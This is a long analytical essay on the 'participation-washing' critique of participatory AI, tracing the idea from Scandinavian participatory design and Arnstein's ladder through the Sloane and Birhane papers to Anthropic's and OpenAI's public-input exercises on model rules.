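# The participation-washing critique of participatory AI

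## What participation-washing means and where the charge comes from

Participatory AI involves people outside the development team, especially those a system will affect, in designing, building or governing AI. The participation-washing critique holds that companies and public bodies can use this involvement to look accountable while keeping every real decision for themselves. Two papers brought the charge into AI research. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) warned the field against "participation-washing" in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, and Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022) explained what the term covers in *Power to the People?*. Neither paper rejects participation or deals mainly with software for online group deliberation.

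*From inclusion to illusion* (Corsi, Melis and colleagues, 2025) credits the 2020 paper by Sloane and colleagues with coining the term "participation-washing". Sloane and colleagues don't claim to have coined it. They describe a "familiar-sounding impulse" that they had already seen in international development, corporate "co-creation" sessions, philanthropy and urban planning, and most of the charge comes from those older fields.

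### Participation before AI

Participatory design began in the early 1970s, when the Norwegian computer scientist Kristen Nygaard worked with the Iron and Metalworkers Union so that its members could influence the computer systems being introduced in their workplaces, as Kuhn and Winograd recount in *Participatory Design*. Ehn, a researcher on the later union projects, describes in *Scandinavian Design* a 1975 Norwegian agreement that let unions appoint "data shop stewards" and a 1977 Swedish act that required employers to negotiate with the local union before any major change in production. The researchers on these projects assumed that managers and workers wanted different things, and they deliberately sided with the workers.

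The Scandinavian tradition gives later critics an ideal of workers' control more than examples of workers having it. Under the Swedish act, the employer still decided alone whenever talks failed. Kraft and Bansler (1992), in *The Collective Resource Approach*, concluded that Scandinavian unions had little or no authority, depending on the country, to block what management proposed. They cite UTOPIA, a project in which graphic workers and researchers designed a newspaper production system and a more democratic way of organising the work around it. The Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet bought the technology, but its management refused the new organisation of work, and the journalists' union also opposed the experiment.

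In the late 1970s, IBM developed Joint Application Design, a tightly structured meeting, run by a trained facilitator, in which future users help specify a system. Carmel, Whitaker and George (1992), in *Participatory Design versus Joint Application Design*, contrast the American method's goals of faster development and better systems with the Scandinavian goal of giving workers control over their work and their lives. In the American sessions, an executive sponsor set the project's purpose and usually stayed away for part or all of the meeting. Birhane and colleagues describe the corporate practice of these years as an adoption of participatory design that improved products but was very unlikely to empower the people who helped.

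Asaro (2000), in *Transforming Society by Transforming Technology*, treats the corporate and union-based methods as independent traditions that ended up with very similar practices, so "adoption" may wrongly suggest that one borrowed from the other. The similarity makes it hard to judge a participatory exercise by watching it, because a workshop that strengthens a union's position can look the same as one that shortens a development cycle. The vocabulary converged as well. By 1992 Kraft and Bansler were complaining that US employers had taken over the word "empowerment" for a new system of managerial control.

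Colonial governments used participation much earlier. Birhane and colleagues point to British rule in Africa in the 1920s, when administrators governed through local chiefs and customs to bind local people to colonial rules, and claimed legitimacy from their involvement. *A new continuity with colonial administration*, an article on development management, traces the participatory methods in World Bank and IMF poverty programmes back to John Collier, who ran the US Bureau of Indian Affairs from 1933 to 1945 and favoured indirect rule, meaning government of a people through its own institutions. According to the article, the limited autonomy his methods granted helped keep the governing power in place. Cornwall (2006), in *Historical perspectives on participation in development*, likewise finds colonial precedents for the enthusiasm for participation that spread through aid organisations in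 the 1990s. Sloane and colleagues take from the development field the phrase "manufactured consent" and the observation that development agencies saw participation as a way to overcome local resistance to their schemes.

Colonial precedents alone prove little about a participatory workshop held today, but they do show that people can take part sincerely, and even run some of their own affairs, within a plan they never had the chance to reject.

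### Arnstein's ladder

The critique uses a scale of participation that comes from American city planning. Sherry Arnstein had advised the US housing department on citizen participation in Model Cities, a federal programme for poor neighbourhoods, and had watched officials call almost anything participation. In *A Ladder Of Citizen Participation*, Arnstein (1969) sorted what she saw into eight rungs by how much power citizens had over the result.

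| Rung | What happens | Group |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | Officials put people on rubber-stamp committees to win their support | Nonparticipation |
| 2. Therapy | Officials try to cure the participants instead of fixing what they complain about | Nonparticipation |
| 3. Informing | Officials explain; nothing flows back | Tokenism |
| 4. Consultation | Officials ask for opinions and give no assurance of using them | Tokenism |
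| 5. Placation | A few citizens advise; officials keep the right to decide | Tokenism |
| 6. Partnership | Both sides share decisions under rules that neither can change alone | Citizen power |
| 7. Delegated power | Citizens hold most of the seats, or a veto, on a particular plan | Citizen power |
| 8. Citizen control | Citizens govern and manage the programme | Citizen power |

Her central claim is that participation without a redistribution of power "maintains the status quo". Such participation lets power-holders say that they considered all sides, while only some of those sides benefit. In New Haven, Connecticut, for example, officials called 300 residents to a meeting about a grant proposal that the residents had no part in writing. The officials told them that the meeting was itself "participation in planning" and asked for a show of hands on whether they favoured a health clinic.

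The outcome was different in Philadelphia, but only because residents threatened to protest against the city's application for federal money. They rewrote the application's section on participation. They gained five of the eleven seats on the policy committee, more than $20,000 a month for their organisation and its own technical staff, and a rule that the city had to settle its differences with them before any plan could go to the city council. Federal law still gave the council the final decision.

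Arnstein's claim that participation without redistributed power preserves the status quo is partly true by definition, since she uses "citizen participation" as another name for citizen power. The rest is a claim about consequences, and her own paper contains a case against its broadest reading. Planners in Denver had assumed that poor residents overpaying at local shops needed consumer education. Residents told them that those shops gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, and the two sides agreed to drop the education programme and set up credit institutions. This was consultation, the fourth rung of her ladder. It changed the plan but not who had the power to make the next one, so the claim holds for the distribution of authority but not for every outcome.

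She also acknowledged that the ladder is crude. Real participation might have 150 rungs, neither side is a single bloc, and the same practice can occur on any rung. For example, an agency may hire poor residents for their skills or to keep them quiet.

### What counts as washing

Sloane and colleagues use "participation-washing" as a warning but never formally define it. Birhane and colleagues come closest to a definition, in one sentence of their introduction. In their account, participation-washing occurs when organisers mislabel an effort as participation, carry it out weakly, or co-opt the participants' voice for aims fixed beforehand.

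This definition is broad because an activity has to meet only one of the three criteria, and none of them requires bad faith. Read literally, the second would include a community group that ran a sincere but clumsy workshop and said so. A "wash" implies a misleading surface, so the definition works better if it includes the act of presentation. Participation-washing is presenting an activity as participation when it is mislabelled, weakly carried out, or in the service of aims already decided.

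Participation-washing is easily confused with several related ideas. One is co-optation, in which a more powerful body uses participants' work, voice or consent for its own ends. This can happen even when the participation is genuine. Birhane and colleagues describe a self-organised community of more than 400 people working on machine translation for African languages, who voted on their own meeting agendas. Companies could still take the resulting data and build products that return little to the speakers of those languages.

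A participatory process is captured when the body it was meant to check controls it, whether through funding, the agenda, the choice of participants or the interpretation of results. Scandinavian union researchers worried about this early. Kraft and Bansler report that these researchers thought workers in management's project groups were likely to end up as "hostages", and advised unions to join only if they ran parallel groups of their own. The charge of washing, by contrast, is about what somebody claims for the process.

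Inclusion means having a place in the group. Birhane and colleagues note that a person can be included without ever voting, writing or acting. A community that openly refuses to join, however, may be participating forcefully.

The sources disagree about whether consultation counts as participation. Arnstein treats it as a token form of participation, a legitimate step that becomes a sham when it is the only one. Sloane and colleagues accept it as one form of participation, whereas Birhane and colleagues list it among the activities that people should not confuse with participation. On any of these views, a body can consult honestly if it asks for opinions and says that it will keep the decision for itself. The problem starts when it does not say so. *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, a guest post on the OECD's AI policy site,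 distinguishes gathering input for someone else's decision from binding power over a system, and observes that "We consulted the community" can become a justification for deployment.

That justification relies on the difference between having a right to decide and being believed to have one. Perceived legitimacy is how far people think a body is entitled to decide, whether or not it is. Either can exist without the other. In the Model Cities programme, elected councils held the final legal say, although many residents distrusted city hall. A private company might run a well-liked public exercise and win a great deal of trust without acquiring any authority over the people affected. Birhane and colleagues insist that participatory activities convened by private actors cannot replace decision-makers' accountability to citizens in a democracy, and should not be treated as if they do. A survey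 showing that the public trusts a process therefore measures perceived legitimacy, not whether the body running the process has a right to decide.

### One workshop, five changes

In an invented example, a housing authority signs a contract for software that scores applicants for its flats. Two months later it invites thirty tenants to a single unpaid evening workshop on the wording of rejection letters. Nobody present can stop or alter the purchase, but the authority then announces that tenants "helped shape" its new screening system. This case has all three marks of participation-washing. The announcement misdescribes a discussion about letters, one evening allows little participation, and the tenants' attendance lends support to a purchase they had no say in.

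If the workshop came before the signature and nothing else changed, the participation-washing label would still apply. The earlier date would help only if the tenants could discuss the purchase itself, and they would still be discussing letters.

Suppose instead that the meeting keeps its original date but has an open agenda, so tenants can ask whether the authority should score applicants by software at all. This is one of the questions that Birhane and colleagues want organisers to allow for. But the contract is already signed, and the tenants cannot undo it. If the authority still announces that they helped shape the system, the participation-washing label applies, perhaps with more force, because the authority can now cite a debate that had no effect on the result. The case would be harder to judge if the contract had a break clause and the authority were really willing to use it.

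Paying participants fifty dollars each would answer the complaint that the authority is using free labour, and Sloane and colleagues do ask for consent and compensation where participation is work. But the charge of participation-washing would still apply, because the payment would not change the decision or the announcement. Residents in Philadelphia had seats and a veto in addition to $7 a meeting.

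Letting tenants stay away without risk to their tenancies makes the exercise less coercive, but it is still participation-washing. The label no longer applies if the tenants' association can stop the software from going live, because the aim is then not fixed beforehand, and "helped shape" fairly describes people who could have said no. There could still be other complaints, such as capture, if the authority picked the association's leaders or denied them an independent technical adviser. A veto also doesn't fix the exclusion of housing applicants. They were never invited to take part, although they have the most to lose because the software scores them and not sitting tenants.

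Finally, suppose the original workshop keeps its late date, narrow agenda, lack of pay and lack of power, and only the announcement changes. The authority now says that it chose the software itself, later asked thirty tenants about the letters, and rewrote two of the letters as a result. This is limited consultation, but it is honestly described, so it is no longer participation-washing. Arnstein would still object, because the tenants have as little power as before. The authority's legal right to buy the software is unchanged, but it can no longer answer doubts about the purchase by claiming that the tenants supported it.

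## The arguments of the two founding papers

Sloane and colleagues wrote their paper for a 2020 workshop whose organisers wanted to make machine learning more democratic and participatory. They replied that machine learning already depends on people's participation, and that many of those people never agreed to take part. They published a revised version in 2022, at the same conference where Birhane and colleagues presented their paper.

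### Work, consultation and justice

"Participation as work" covers anyone whose activity helps to build or improve a system. For example, researchers trained much of modern image recognition on ImageNet, a collection of millions of photographs. Hundreds of thousands of people took the photographs, and workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, labelled them. Other people contribute without noticing. They classify images when they pick out pictures in a reCAPTCHA, the test that websites use to tell people from bots, and they help Google predict traffic when they drive with Google Maps open.

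Sloane and colleagues object that this work is often done without consent, credit or pay. Consent forms and small payments don't fully answer this objection. In the 2022 version, they describe Google contractors who collected selfies from members of minority groups and offered token rewards for a signature. They note that people in such schemes often have little power to refuse the money and often get partial or deceptive information before they consent.

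"Participation as consultation" means short projects in which designers ask various groups for their views at some stage. Worries about intellectual property and cost keep these projects short. Sloane and colleagues also describe a problem from urban planning, where developers who must hold a workshop to get a city permit may ignore what people say there.

"Participation as justice" means a long partnership, with frequent contact and benefits for both sides, in which designers work with people instead of for them. The category also includes outright opposition, such as the tenants' fight against their landlord's plan to install facial recognition at Atlantic Towers in Brooklyn. It is the vaguest category because it includes research methods, disability activism and the tech workers' movement. Duration alone can't qualify a project, because a company could run a powerless advisory panel for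 ten years.

### The argument from scale

The core of the 2020 paper is an argument about why companies would struggle to do better even if they wanted to. It has four steps:

1. Participation is useful because people know their own circumstances. What they contribute belongs to a particular context.
2. Commercial machine learning makes money by spreading beyond the context in which developers built it. The promise is that patterns learned from a limited dataset will hold elsewhere, so that each new use adds little cost.
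3. In a new context the system makes new mistakes, and somebody has to correct them or supply more data. Meaningful participation there needs new partners and a new budget.
4. Paying for this every time would eat into the savings that made expansion attractive. Companies therefore have a reason to consult early and then stop, and the early participants' contribution counts for less as the product spreads.

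When an AI system expands to new places and consultation stops, users there still participate by putting up with its errors and submitting corrections, usually without pay. Expansion therefore tends to replace consultation with unpaid work.

This argument about costs and incentives does not prove that scale and participation are incompatible, and Sloane and colleagues themselves conclude that "budgets must be set aside". They also don't measure how quickly the value of early participation fades, which must vary a lot. For example, a blind tester who finds that an app's buttons have no labels has helped blind users everywhere, but a tenant's knowledge of one housing office may be useless in the next city.

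Sloane and colleagues make recommendations for each of the three forms of participation. For participation as work, they call for consent and pay, and want companies to tell people when they are contributing and to offer alternatives. A company could, for instance, put a notice in Google Maps when it uses movement data for training, or offer another security check in place of reCAPTCHA. For participation as consultation, organisers should design each consultation for its context and keep records that others can learn from. Participation as justice, they argue, has to be genuine and long-term, and companies that use its language without practising it are co-opting it. They also propose a searchable database of failures from all fields of design, especially failures of participation. It would link each failure to social conditions such as racial or class inequality, and would record cases where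 people deliberately refused to be counted.

The advice on justice is hard to reconcile with another remark in the paper. Sloane and colleagues write that design justice in a corporate context "can almost be seen as an oxymoron", because the capitalist logic of machine learning makes just products appear impossible. If so, they are advising companies to do something companies can't do. The 2022 wording is milder in one respect, since it calls this logic only "often oppressive". But they also extend the worry to the public sector and add that participation is "necessarily extractive" at the level of design, development and deployment.

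The recommendations conflict much less if they are meant for different audiences. A company can pay content moderators fairly without becoming just. The advice on justice would then be guidance for noncommercial groups and a warning to companies against calling their work just. The phrase "necessarily extractive" is harder to defend because it makes no exception for projects that a community runs for itself.

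### Participation by domain

The problem of scale looks worse for foundation models, general-purpose systems such as GPT-4 that a developer trains once and others adapt to many tasks. Suresh, Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, accept much of the argument. They describe a "participatory ceiling", a limit on how far affected people can shape a model meant for almost every use. The ceiling exists because the companies have little incentive to share control and because people reason best about concrete situations. A teacher, for example, can judge the risks of a tutoring program in her own classroom much more easily than whether a general model should put respect above clarity.

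The proposed solution is to organise participation by domain. A "subfloor" of shared data, tools and rules for one field, such as health care or journalism, would sit between the general model (the "foundation") and a specific application (the "surface"). Nonprofits, unions or local governments would mostly own it. In one example, patient groups pool recordings of under-represented dialects and accents, use them to adapt a shared speech-to-text model, and audit it for dangers they know about. Each clinic then decides with its patients whether to use software that transcribes appointments.

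This is a good answer to the third step of the argument from scale. If many clinics share one body of dialect data, the second clinic has to organise much less participation than the first. It still has to hold its own deliberation, and the developer of the general model still decides what goes into it. Suresh and colleagues hope that people could use subfloors to bargain with developers. In their journalism example, newsrooms and writers organise through a union to demand payment for training data.

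All of their case studies are hypothetical, so nobody knows yet whether the bargaining would work. They also concede that the layers make it harder to say who is responsible for harm, that powerful actors could use a subfloor for participation-washing, and that the work would fall on people who may have little time for it. In *Participatory AI*, Young calls the tensions between community input and centralised technology deep but "not irresoluble". That seems right about the cost of participation, but the domain layer doesn't change who controls the underlying model.

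### Three modes of participation

Birhane and colleagues sort participation by its purpose, whereas Sloane and colleagues sort it mainly by the relationship between designers and participants. Some organisers want to improve an algorithm's performance, so they give people fixed roles and small tasks, such as labelling data. In one project, researchers hired young people who had once been involved with gangs to interpret gang-related Twitter posts. This kind of participation can make a system more accurate and inclusive, but the participants may never learn what the larger system is for.

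Other organisers want to improve a process, usually the design of a product, and use surveys, focus groups or co-design sessions. Participants can influence how the product works, within limits that the designers set. In the third mode, collective exploration, the community sets the agenda based on its own needs and can drop the project. Collective exploration takes a lot of time and money. Birhane and colleagues think it is rare in AI because the field values efficiency, novelty and record-breaking results.

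Later evidence supports the two papers' view that participation rarely gives people real power. Delgado, Yang and colleagues reviewed 80 research papers and interviewed 12 of their authors for *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023). Most projects consulted people on separate details of implementation but gave them no power over the main design decisions. The researchers interviewed often wanted to do more but lacked the time or resources.

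### Masakhane and the open-data problem

The first of Birhane and colleagues' three cases is Masakhane, the African translation community. According to the project's own account, *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues, 2020), Masakhane gained more than 400 participants from at least 20 countries within a year. Members needed no qualifications and could change roles, so a person who joined to get teaching materials translated might end up training models. They published 46 benchmarks (reference results for later systems to beat) for translation from English into 39 African languages and for a few other language pairs.

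Participation also improved the science. Eleven volunteers, often with help from family or friends, checked 707 translations in ten days. Their corrections showed that the automatic scores had overestimated translation quality in almost every language tested.

Birhane and colleagues see a danger of co-optation in Masakhane's open release of its work. Some Nigerian members were translating their own undergraduate theses and religious stories into Yoruba and Igbo so that models would represent their culture. Under an ordinary open licence, anyone may use such data. *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets* (Okorie and Omino, 2025) reports that a later Masakhane translation project used the Creative Commons licence CC BY 4.0, which permits commercial use with credit.

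Tarkowski (2026) points out in *NOODL An experiment in equitable data licensing* that a researcher in Nairobi and a multinational company get the same licence terms. The company also has computing power, capital and engineers, so it can build a product sooner. Omino explains in *The NOODL license* that such companies market their tools to large customers like governments, which leaves African developers as data collectors. Most of the profit can go elsewhere even though the volunteers took part sincerely, chose to share, and described their project accurately, and the company kept to the licence. Birhane and colleagues add that the company may come to be seen as the authority on the languages themselves. They present this as a risk and don't name a company as an example.

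Their account of Masakhane is somewhat oversimplified. They write that participants crowdsourced the language data, but Nekoto and colleagues trained most of the benchmarks on JW300, a collection of texts from the Jehovah's Witnesses' website. *Multilingual Open Text Release 1* (2022) reports that JW300 had become unavailable because its distributors lacked the copyright holders' permission. According to the case study *Masakhane*, the organisers asked for permission, were refused, and turned to data that communities made themselves. Technology companies were also involved early on. Staff of Google Research and Amazon co-wrote the 2020 paper, and a Google Cloud grant paid for part of the work. The grant makes it harder to separate the grassroots project from the companies that might exploit it, though a grant isn't co-optation.

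### Te Hiku and the Data Cards Playbook

Te Hiku Media, a Māori organisation in New Zealand, made the opposite choice about sharing. It first explained its purpose to elders and won their support. In 2018 the community then recorded and annotated 300 hours of te reo Māori, the Māori language, in ten days. More than 2,500 people signed up to read over 200,000 phrases, according to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*.

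The community then kept the recordings from outside companies. According to Birhane and colleagues, it reasoned that sharing the data would invite companies with no connection to the language to shape its future, so Māori should build the tools themselves and be the first to benefit. The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* reports that contributors keep ownership of what they give. Te Hiku's licence forbids uses such as surveillance.

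Te Hiku is good evidence against the claim that participation in machine learning is necessarily extractive, because the people who supplied the data also decided what to build with it. The drawback of their choice is that outside researchers can't freely build on the recordings, and Masakhane's early progress depended on a corpus that anyone could download. Birhane and colleagues don't say how a community should weigh control of its data against open access.

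The remaining case is the Data Cards Playbook, a set of activities and templates for documenting datasets. It helps teams identify who has a stake in a dataset, decide whom the documentation is for, and then test and refine it. Birhane and colleagues accept that this can make AI systems more accurate and transparent, but they object that participants are given predetermined tasks and almost no room to discuss what the system is for. Good documentation could equally improve a computer vision system that targets refugees.

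### Questioning the product, and the limits of private participation

Birhane and colleagues end their paper with 17 questions for anyone planning a participatory project. In the seventh, they ask what mechanism lets participants "question the existence of the product/tool itself", rather than help reduce its harms or improve its benefits. The Playbook has no such mechanism, whereas Te Hiku's community could have abandoned the whole idea. But a right to question a product is weaker than a right to stop it. The tenants in the invented case, for example, could debate a contract that was already signed.

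Their claim that privately convened participation cannot replace democratic accountability goes further. It rests on citizens' right to determine the practices that govern their lives, whereas people invited to a company's workshop have only the influence the company grants them. This difference matters most on issues of major public concern or where the state uses force to apply the law. Better recruitment or longer discussion would not change it, because the participants would still have no authority to decide for everyone else.

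The claim allows private consultation, but not as a substitute for democratic approval. But Birhane and colleagues don't say who should decide which choices about an AI system are important enough to need that approval. Until a legislature acts, the company decides by default.

### Critics inside the industry

Birhane and colleagues write that participation "should continue to grow and be refined" as a way to empower communities. Abeba Birhane did the work as a DeepMind intern, and her co-authors all worked at Google or at DeepMind, its sister company.

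Those affiliations don't make the arguments wrong. The claim about democracy should be judged on its reasoning, and it doesn't help a company that might want to present its own workshops as a public mandate. If anything, criticism from inside carries some extra weight. However, the affiliations could have influenced the choice of examples. None of the three cases is a company asking the public to shape one of its own models, although the best-known exercises of that kind came later. The Playbook is a Google product, but the paper credits it only to "a team of researchers", and readers can't tell whether this was caution, habit or an oversight. The paper also doesn't show that Google or DeepMind accepted its conclusions. The other founding paper isn't wholly independent of industry either, since one of its authors had moved to the software company Workday by 2022.

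### Where the two papers agree and differ

Both papers argue that companies can profit from participation while the participants gain little, and both favor long-term relationships over one-off events. They also agree that refusal can be a form of participation, as with the Brooklyn tenants and the Māori speakers who withheld their data.

The two papers disagree about whether people who don't know they are contributing count as participants. Sloane and colleagues count a driver whose phone feeds Google's traffic predictions as a participant, and argue that Google should at least ask for the driver's consent. Birhane and colleagues hold that people can participate only if they know they are doing so. The wider definition draws attention to unpaid labour, but it also lets a company count all its users as participants. The narrower definition prevents this but risks leaving those users out of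 the discussion.

They also disagree about the main obstacle. Sloane and colleagues stress the economics of scale, while Birhane and colleagues worry more about confusing participation with other things, including democratic government. A company that paid for serious participation in every country where it operates would answer much of the argument from scale, but it would still have no right to decide matters that belong to those countries' citizens.

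## Whether company-run public input lends legitimacy without sharing power

The best-known exercises in which AI companies asked the public how their own models should behave came after the two founding papers. They have given critics a stronger argument than the complaint about mislabelled workshops. According to this argument, a public-input process does more than waste the participants' time, because it also changes what everybody else thinks of the company. The argument has five premises:

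1. The company sets the questions, picks the participants and interprets the answers.
2. It can ignore the result.
3. It presents the exercise as the public shaping AI.
4. This makes more people believe that the company is entitled to decide.
5. Those people then press less hard for laws or other outside control.

The argument that company-run public input lends legitimacy without sharing power draws its premises from different sources. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) reviewed the published documentation of six families of language models and concluded that developers, acting for their companies, mostly choose the values themselves. In *Going public*, Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023) found that participation in commercial labs gives participants no decision-making power. The evidence for how companies present their public input exercises comes from their own announcements. The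 claim about legitimacy goes back to Arnstein, who wrote that hollow participation lets power-holders say they considered all sides.

The claim that company-run input weakens demands for law has the least support. It resembles Sloane and colleagues' remark that development agencies used participation to overcome local resistance. Birhane and colleagues say that private exercises cannot replace democratic accountability, but they are describing what such exercises can justify, not predicting their political effects.

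Published documents can settle the first three premises, which concern what a company did and wrote. The last two concern what people come to believe and demand, so testing them requires evidence about those people.

### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a "constitution", a set of written principles that a model uses to judge and revise its own answers. In 2023 Anthropic's constitution was compiled by its staff from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's user agreement. That year the company tried letting the public write one, working with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research group that develops ways for the public to steer new technology.

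Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) reports that about 1,000 US adults were asked to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" Participants could vote on existing rules or add their own using Polis, an open-source platform where people vote on one another's short statements and software finds groups of people who vote alike.

Anthropic didn't control the whole process. Democracy Technologies, an online publication, reports that the Collective Intelligence Project moderated the discussion, kept editorial control and took no money from the company. The organisers screened out people with no prior knowledge of AI to avoid off-topic statements. This was practical, but it made the sample less representative of the people who will live with the technology. The question also limited the subject to a chatbot's rules, so participants had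 no obvious way to ask whether the company should build the chatbot at all.

Most statements drew wide agreement, but two divided the participants: that AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities (56% for, 25% against), and that it should actively correct historical injustices and systemic biases (58% for, 27% against). The organisers left both out for lack of consensus, though they kept rules against encouraging racial or gender discrimination. Requiring consensus stops a narrow majority from imposing its values on everyone, but here it removed two statements that had about twice as many supporters as opponents, both about people already disadvantaged by existing arrangements. Whoever chooses the threshold therefore has a large say in the result, even if the votes are counted honestly.

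Anthropic merged overlapping statements from the public into 75 principles and trained a small experimental model on them. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) reports that the public's constitution shared about half its values with Anthropic's. It put more weight than Anthropic's on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility, and tended more to describe good behaviour to encourage than bad behaviour to avoid. The new model did as well as one trained on Anthropic's constitution in tests of mathematics and language understanding, and people found the two equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's constitution also showed less bias across nine social dimensions.

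The public text caused no measured loss of ability and had some measured benefit, yet Anthropic kept its own constitution for the Claude it sold and never gave the public access to the test model. Caution may explain this choice, since two ability tests on a small model are a weak basis for changing a product, but Anthropic alone made it.

The public text is known to have changed the rules for a released model only once. For Claude 3, released in March 2024, Anthropic added a principle encouraging respect for disability rights and credited this research. Chalkidis also thinks the exercise was the principle's most likely source. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a long explanatory document of its own, so even that addition doesn't automatically carry over. Anthropic's *Claude's constitution* describes Claude as central to the company's commercial success, so the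 company has a financial interest in the content of the rules it writes.

### OpenAI's collective alignment

OpenAI's exercise dealt directly with the rules for its released models. The company publishes a Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, and had already asked around 1,000 people to review model behaviour in pilot studies. In August 2025 it reported the results of a larger effort, which also had about 1,000 participants but drew them from 19 countries, with about a third living in the United States. All participants had to read English but could write in their own languages.

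According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), participants saw between five and twenty prompts, which staff had selected because people might reasonably disagree about the best answer. For each prompt they ranked four answers, explained their ranking, scored criteria that OpenAI had written and added criteria of their own. They didn't read the Model Spec. OpenAI then had an AI model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Spec, and the participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time.

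The 80% figure measures agreement with one model's interpretation of OpenAI's rules, not public approval of the rules themselves. OpenAI warns that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably affected how it applied them. Some of the agreement may come from the model having learned what people like. If the figure counts pairs of answers, random rankings would already agree half the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

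OpenAI turned these gaps into proposed rule changes in two ways. In one, a model looked for patterns of disagreement, drafted new rules and tested whether they brought the model's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and a model then checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed, for example, that participants would want the model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed. OpenAI staff then weighed all the proposals against safety policy, product plans and risks that the survey couldn't measure.

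The announcement describes proposals that OpenAI adopted and others that it didn't. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a software vendor's summary of the announcement, describes one adopted change, which clarified that models may write political content for a broad audience whatever the topic, politician or party, provided that it doesn't manipulate people by exploiting the characteristics of an individual or group. Many participants also wanted political content tailored more closely to particular people, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of large-scale, individually targeted persuasion. A large share supported erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI already favoured in principle but postponed until it had better safeguards.

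OpenAI did not take its final proposals back to the participants, and acknowledges that it may have misread what they meant. It could have checked with them. *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024) describes a policy-drafting project that ended with a public vote on each policy and on the whole set. In another project, 84% of participants said an AI-written statement captured their view on abortion policy "excellently" or "exceptionally".

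OpenAI also says openly that legitimacy is one of its reasons for the work, so critics don't have to guess at a hidden motive. It calls "increasing legitimacy behind how we shape how models behave" a key goal, and worries that a heavily automated process may not provide enough of it. Elected governments want legitimacy too, so wanting it isn't a sign of bad faith.

### Evidence from across the field

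Two older studies suggest that participants in these exercises commonly lack power. In one, Groves and colleagues interviewed 12 people between September 2022 and January 2023, nine of them practitioners in commercial AI labs. They recruited many interviewees through their own contacts or because of a known interest in participation, so the group was probably more enthusiastic about it than the industry as a whole. Even so, the interviewees described scattered projects with little lasting effect. They said that participation was expensive, that they worried about exploiting people, and that it was hard to discuss a general system usefully without a clear context of use.

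They also reported that companies had no incentive to be open about using participation. This complicates the legitimation argument, because a company that wanted participation mainly for its image would have a strong reason to advertise it. The two large exercises came later, and both companies advertised them, so the incentive may have changed once governments and the public started paying close attention to chatbots.

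*The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, the 2023 review of 80 research papers, found the same pattern of consultation without control, and found that some projects used substitutes for the affected people, including algorithms. But it sampled research projects, so it provides little evidence of how often companies do this. Chalkidis's review is more recent and covers five major developers, but it relies on what they chose to publish. He found that they often didn't make clear who had the authority to set a model's objectives.

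### Influence without power

People have influence when their views change what a company decides, and power when they can get or block something even though the company disagrees. Both exercises gave participants influence. The disability principle and the clarification on political content changed the rules for products that very many people use, so the exercises were not just for show. OpenAI wrote in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) that various kinds of public feedback had led to many changes since the first version.

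Neither exercise gave participants power, so the premise that companies can ignore the result is true in both cases. When participants wanted something that OpenAI considered too risky, OpenAI's view prevailed, and its staff still give final approval to every change in the Model Spec. Anthropic chose one idea from the public's text and left the rest.

Some of OpenAI's refusals to follow the survey were reasonable. Participants ranked the answers to each prompt without having to weigh wider trade-offs, such as the appeal of tailored political messages against the danger of large-scale targeted persuasion. Requiring OpenAI to follow the survey would have let a quick ranking task settle a question that needs much more thought. But if the survey was too shallow to bind the company, it also can't count as a public mandate for the rules the company kept.

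The premise that the company controls the process fits OpenAI better than Anthropic. OpenAI chose the prompts, the participants and the method of interpretation, though it published the data so that outsiders could analyse the answers. Anthropic left the moderation to an independent partner but kept control over the training and use of the model.

It is harder to judge how the companies presented the exercises. The Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* said that members of the public had "intentionally directed the behavior of a large language model". This is a fair description of the test model, and Anthropic plainly said that its commercial Claude used a different text. Its claim that the method increases "accountability" is weaker, because participants had no way to hold the company to anything. OpenAI reported its refusals and limitations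 in unusual detail in 2025. By March 2026, however, it was presenting collective alignment as a way to help "keep humanity in control of how AI is used", which a survey that the company can overrule doesn't do. The claim that public input lends legitimacy without sharing power is true of this later statement, but would be unfair to most of what the two companies wrote about their experiments.

Organisers have a good reply to the complaint about power, which is that people should test a method before making it binding. Divya Siddarth of the Collective Intelligence Project told Democracy Technologies that the group could have spent ten years designing a perfect process, but chose to run pilots instead. She hoped such processes would eventually become "encouraged or mandatory". This defence was strong in 2023, but it weakens with each year that companies improve the surveys and still keep the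 final say.

### Effects on perceived legitimacy

The best available test of whether a process can raise perceived legitimacy without giving people power comes from outside the AI companies. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 181 online workers in the United States on "losers' consent", political scientists' term for people's acceptance of a decision that goes against them. Participants voted on proposals such as a $30 minimum wage. Some had first given a 45-minute interview to an AI system about their lives and opinions. Some saw an interactive display of other people's predicted positions, with recordings of their experiences. Everyone then learned that the decision had gone against them.

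People who saw the display trusted the outcome more, by about 0.7 standard deviations, a large difference. They also reported understanding the decision better. Increases in their willingness to comply and their sense that their input mattered were smaller and less certain. Yet the votes had no effect on the outcome, because the researchers had fixed the decisions in advance. They had also selected the displayed profiles so that average support appeared to match those decisions. An organiser who controls what participants see can therefore win their trust in a decision they had no chance of changing.

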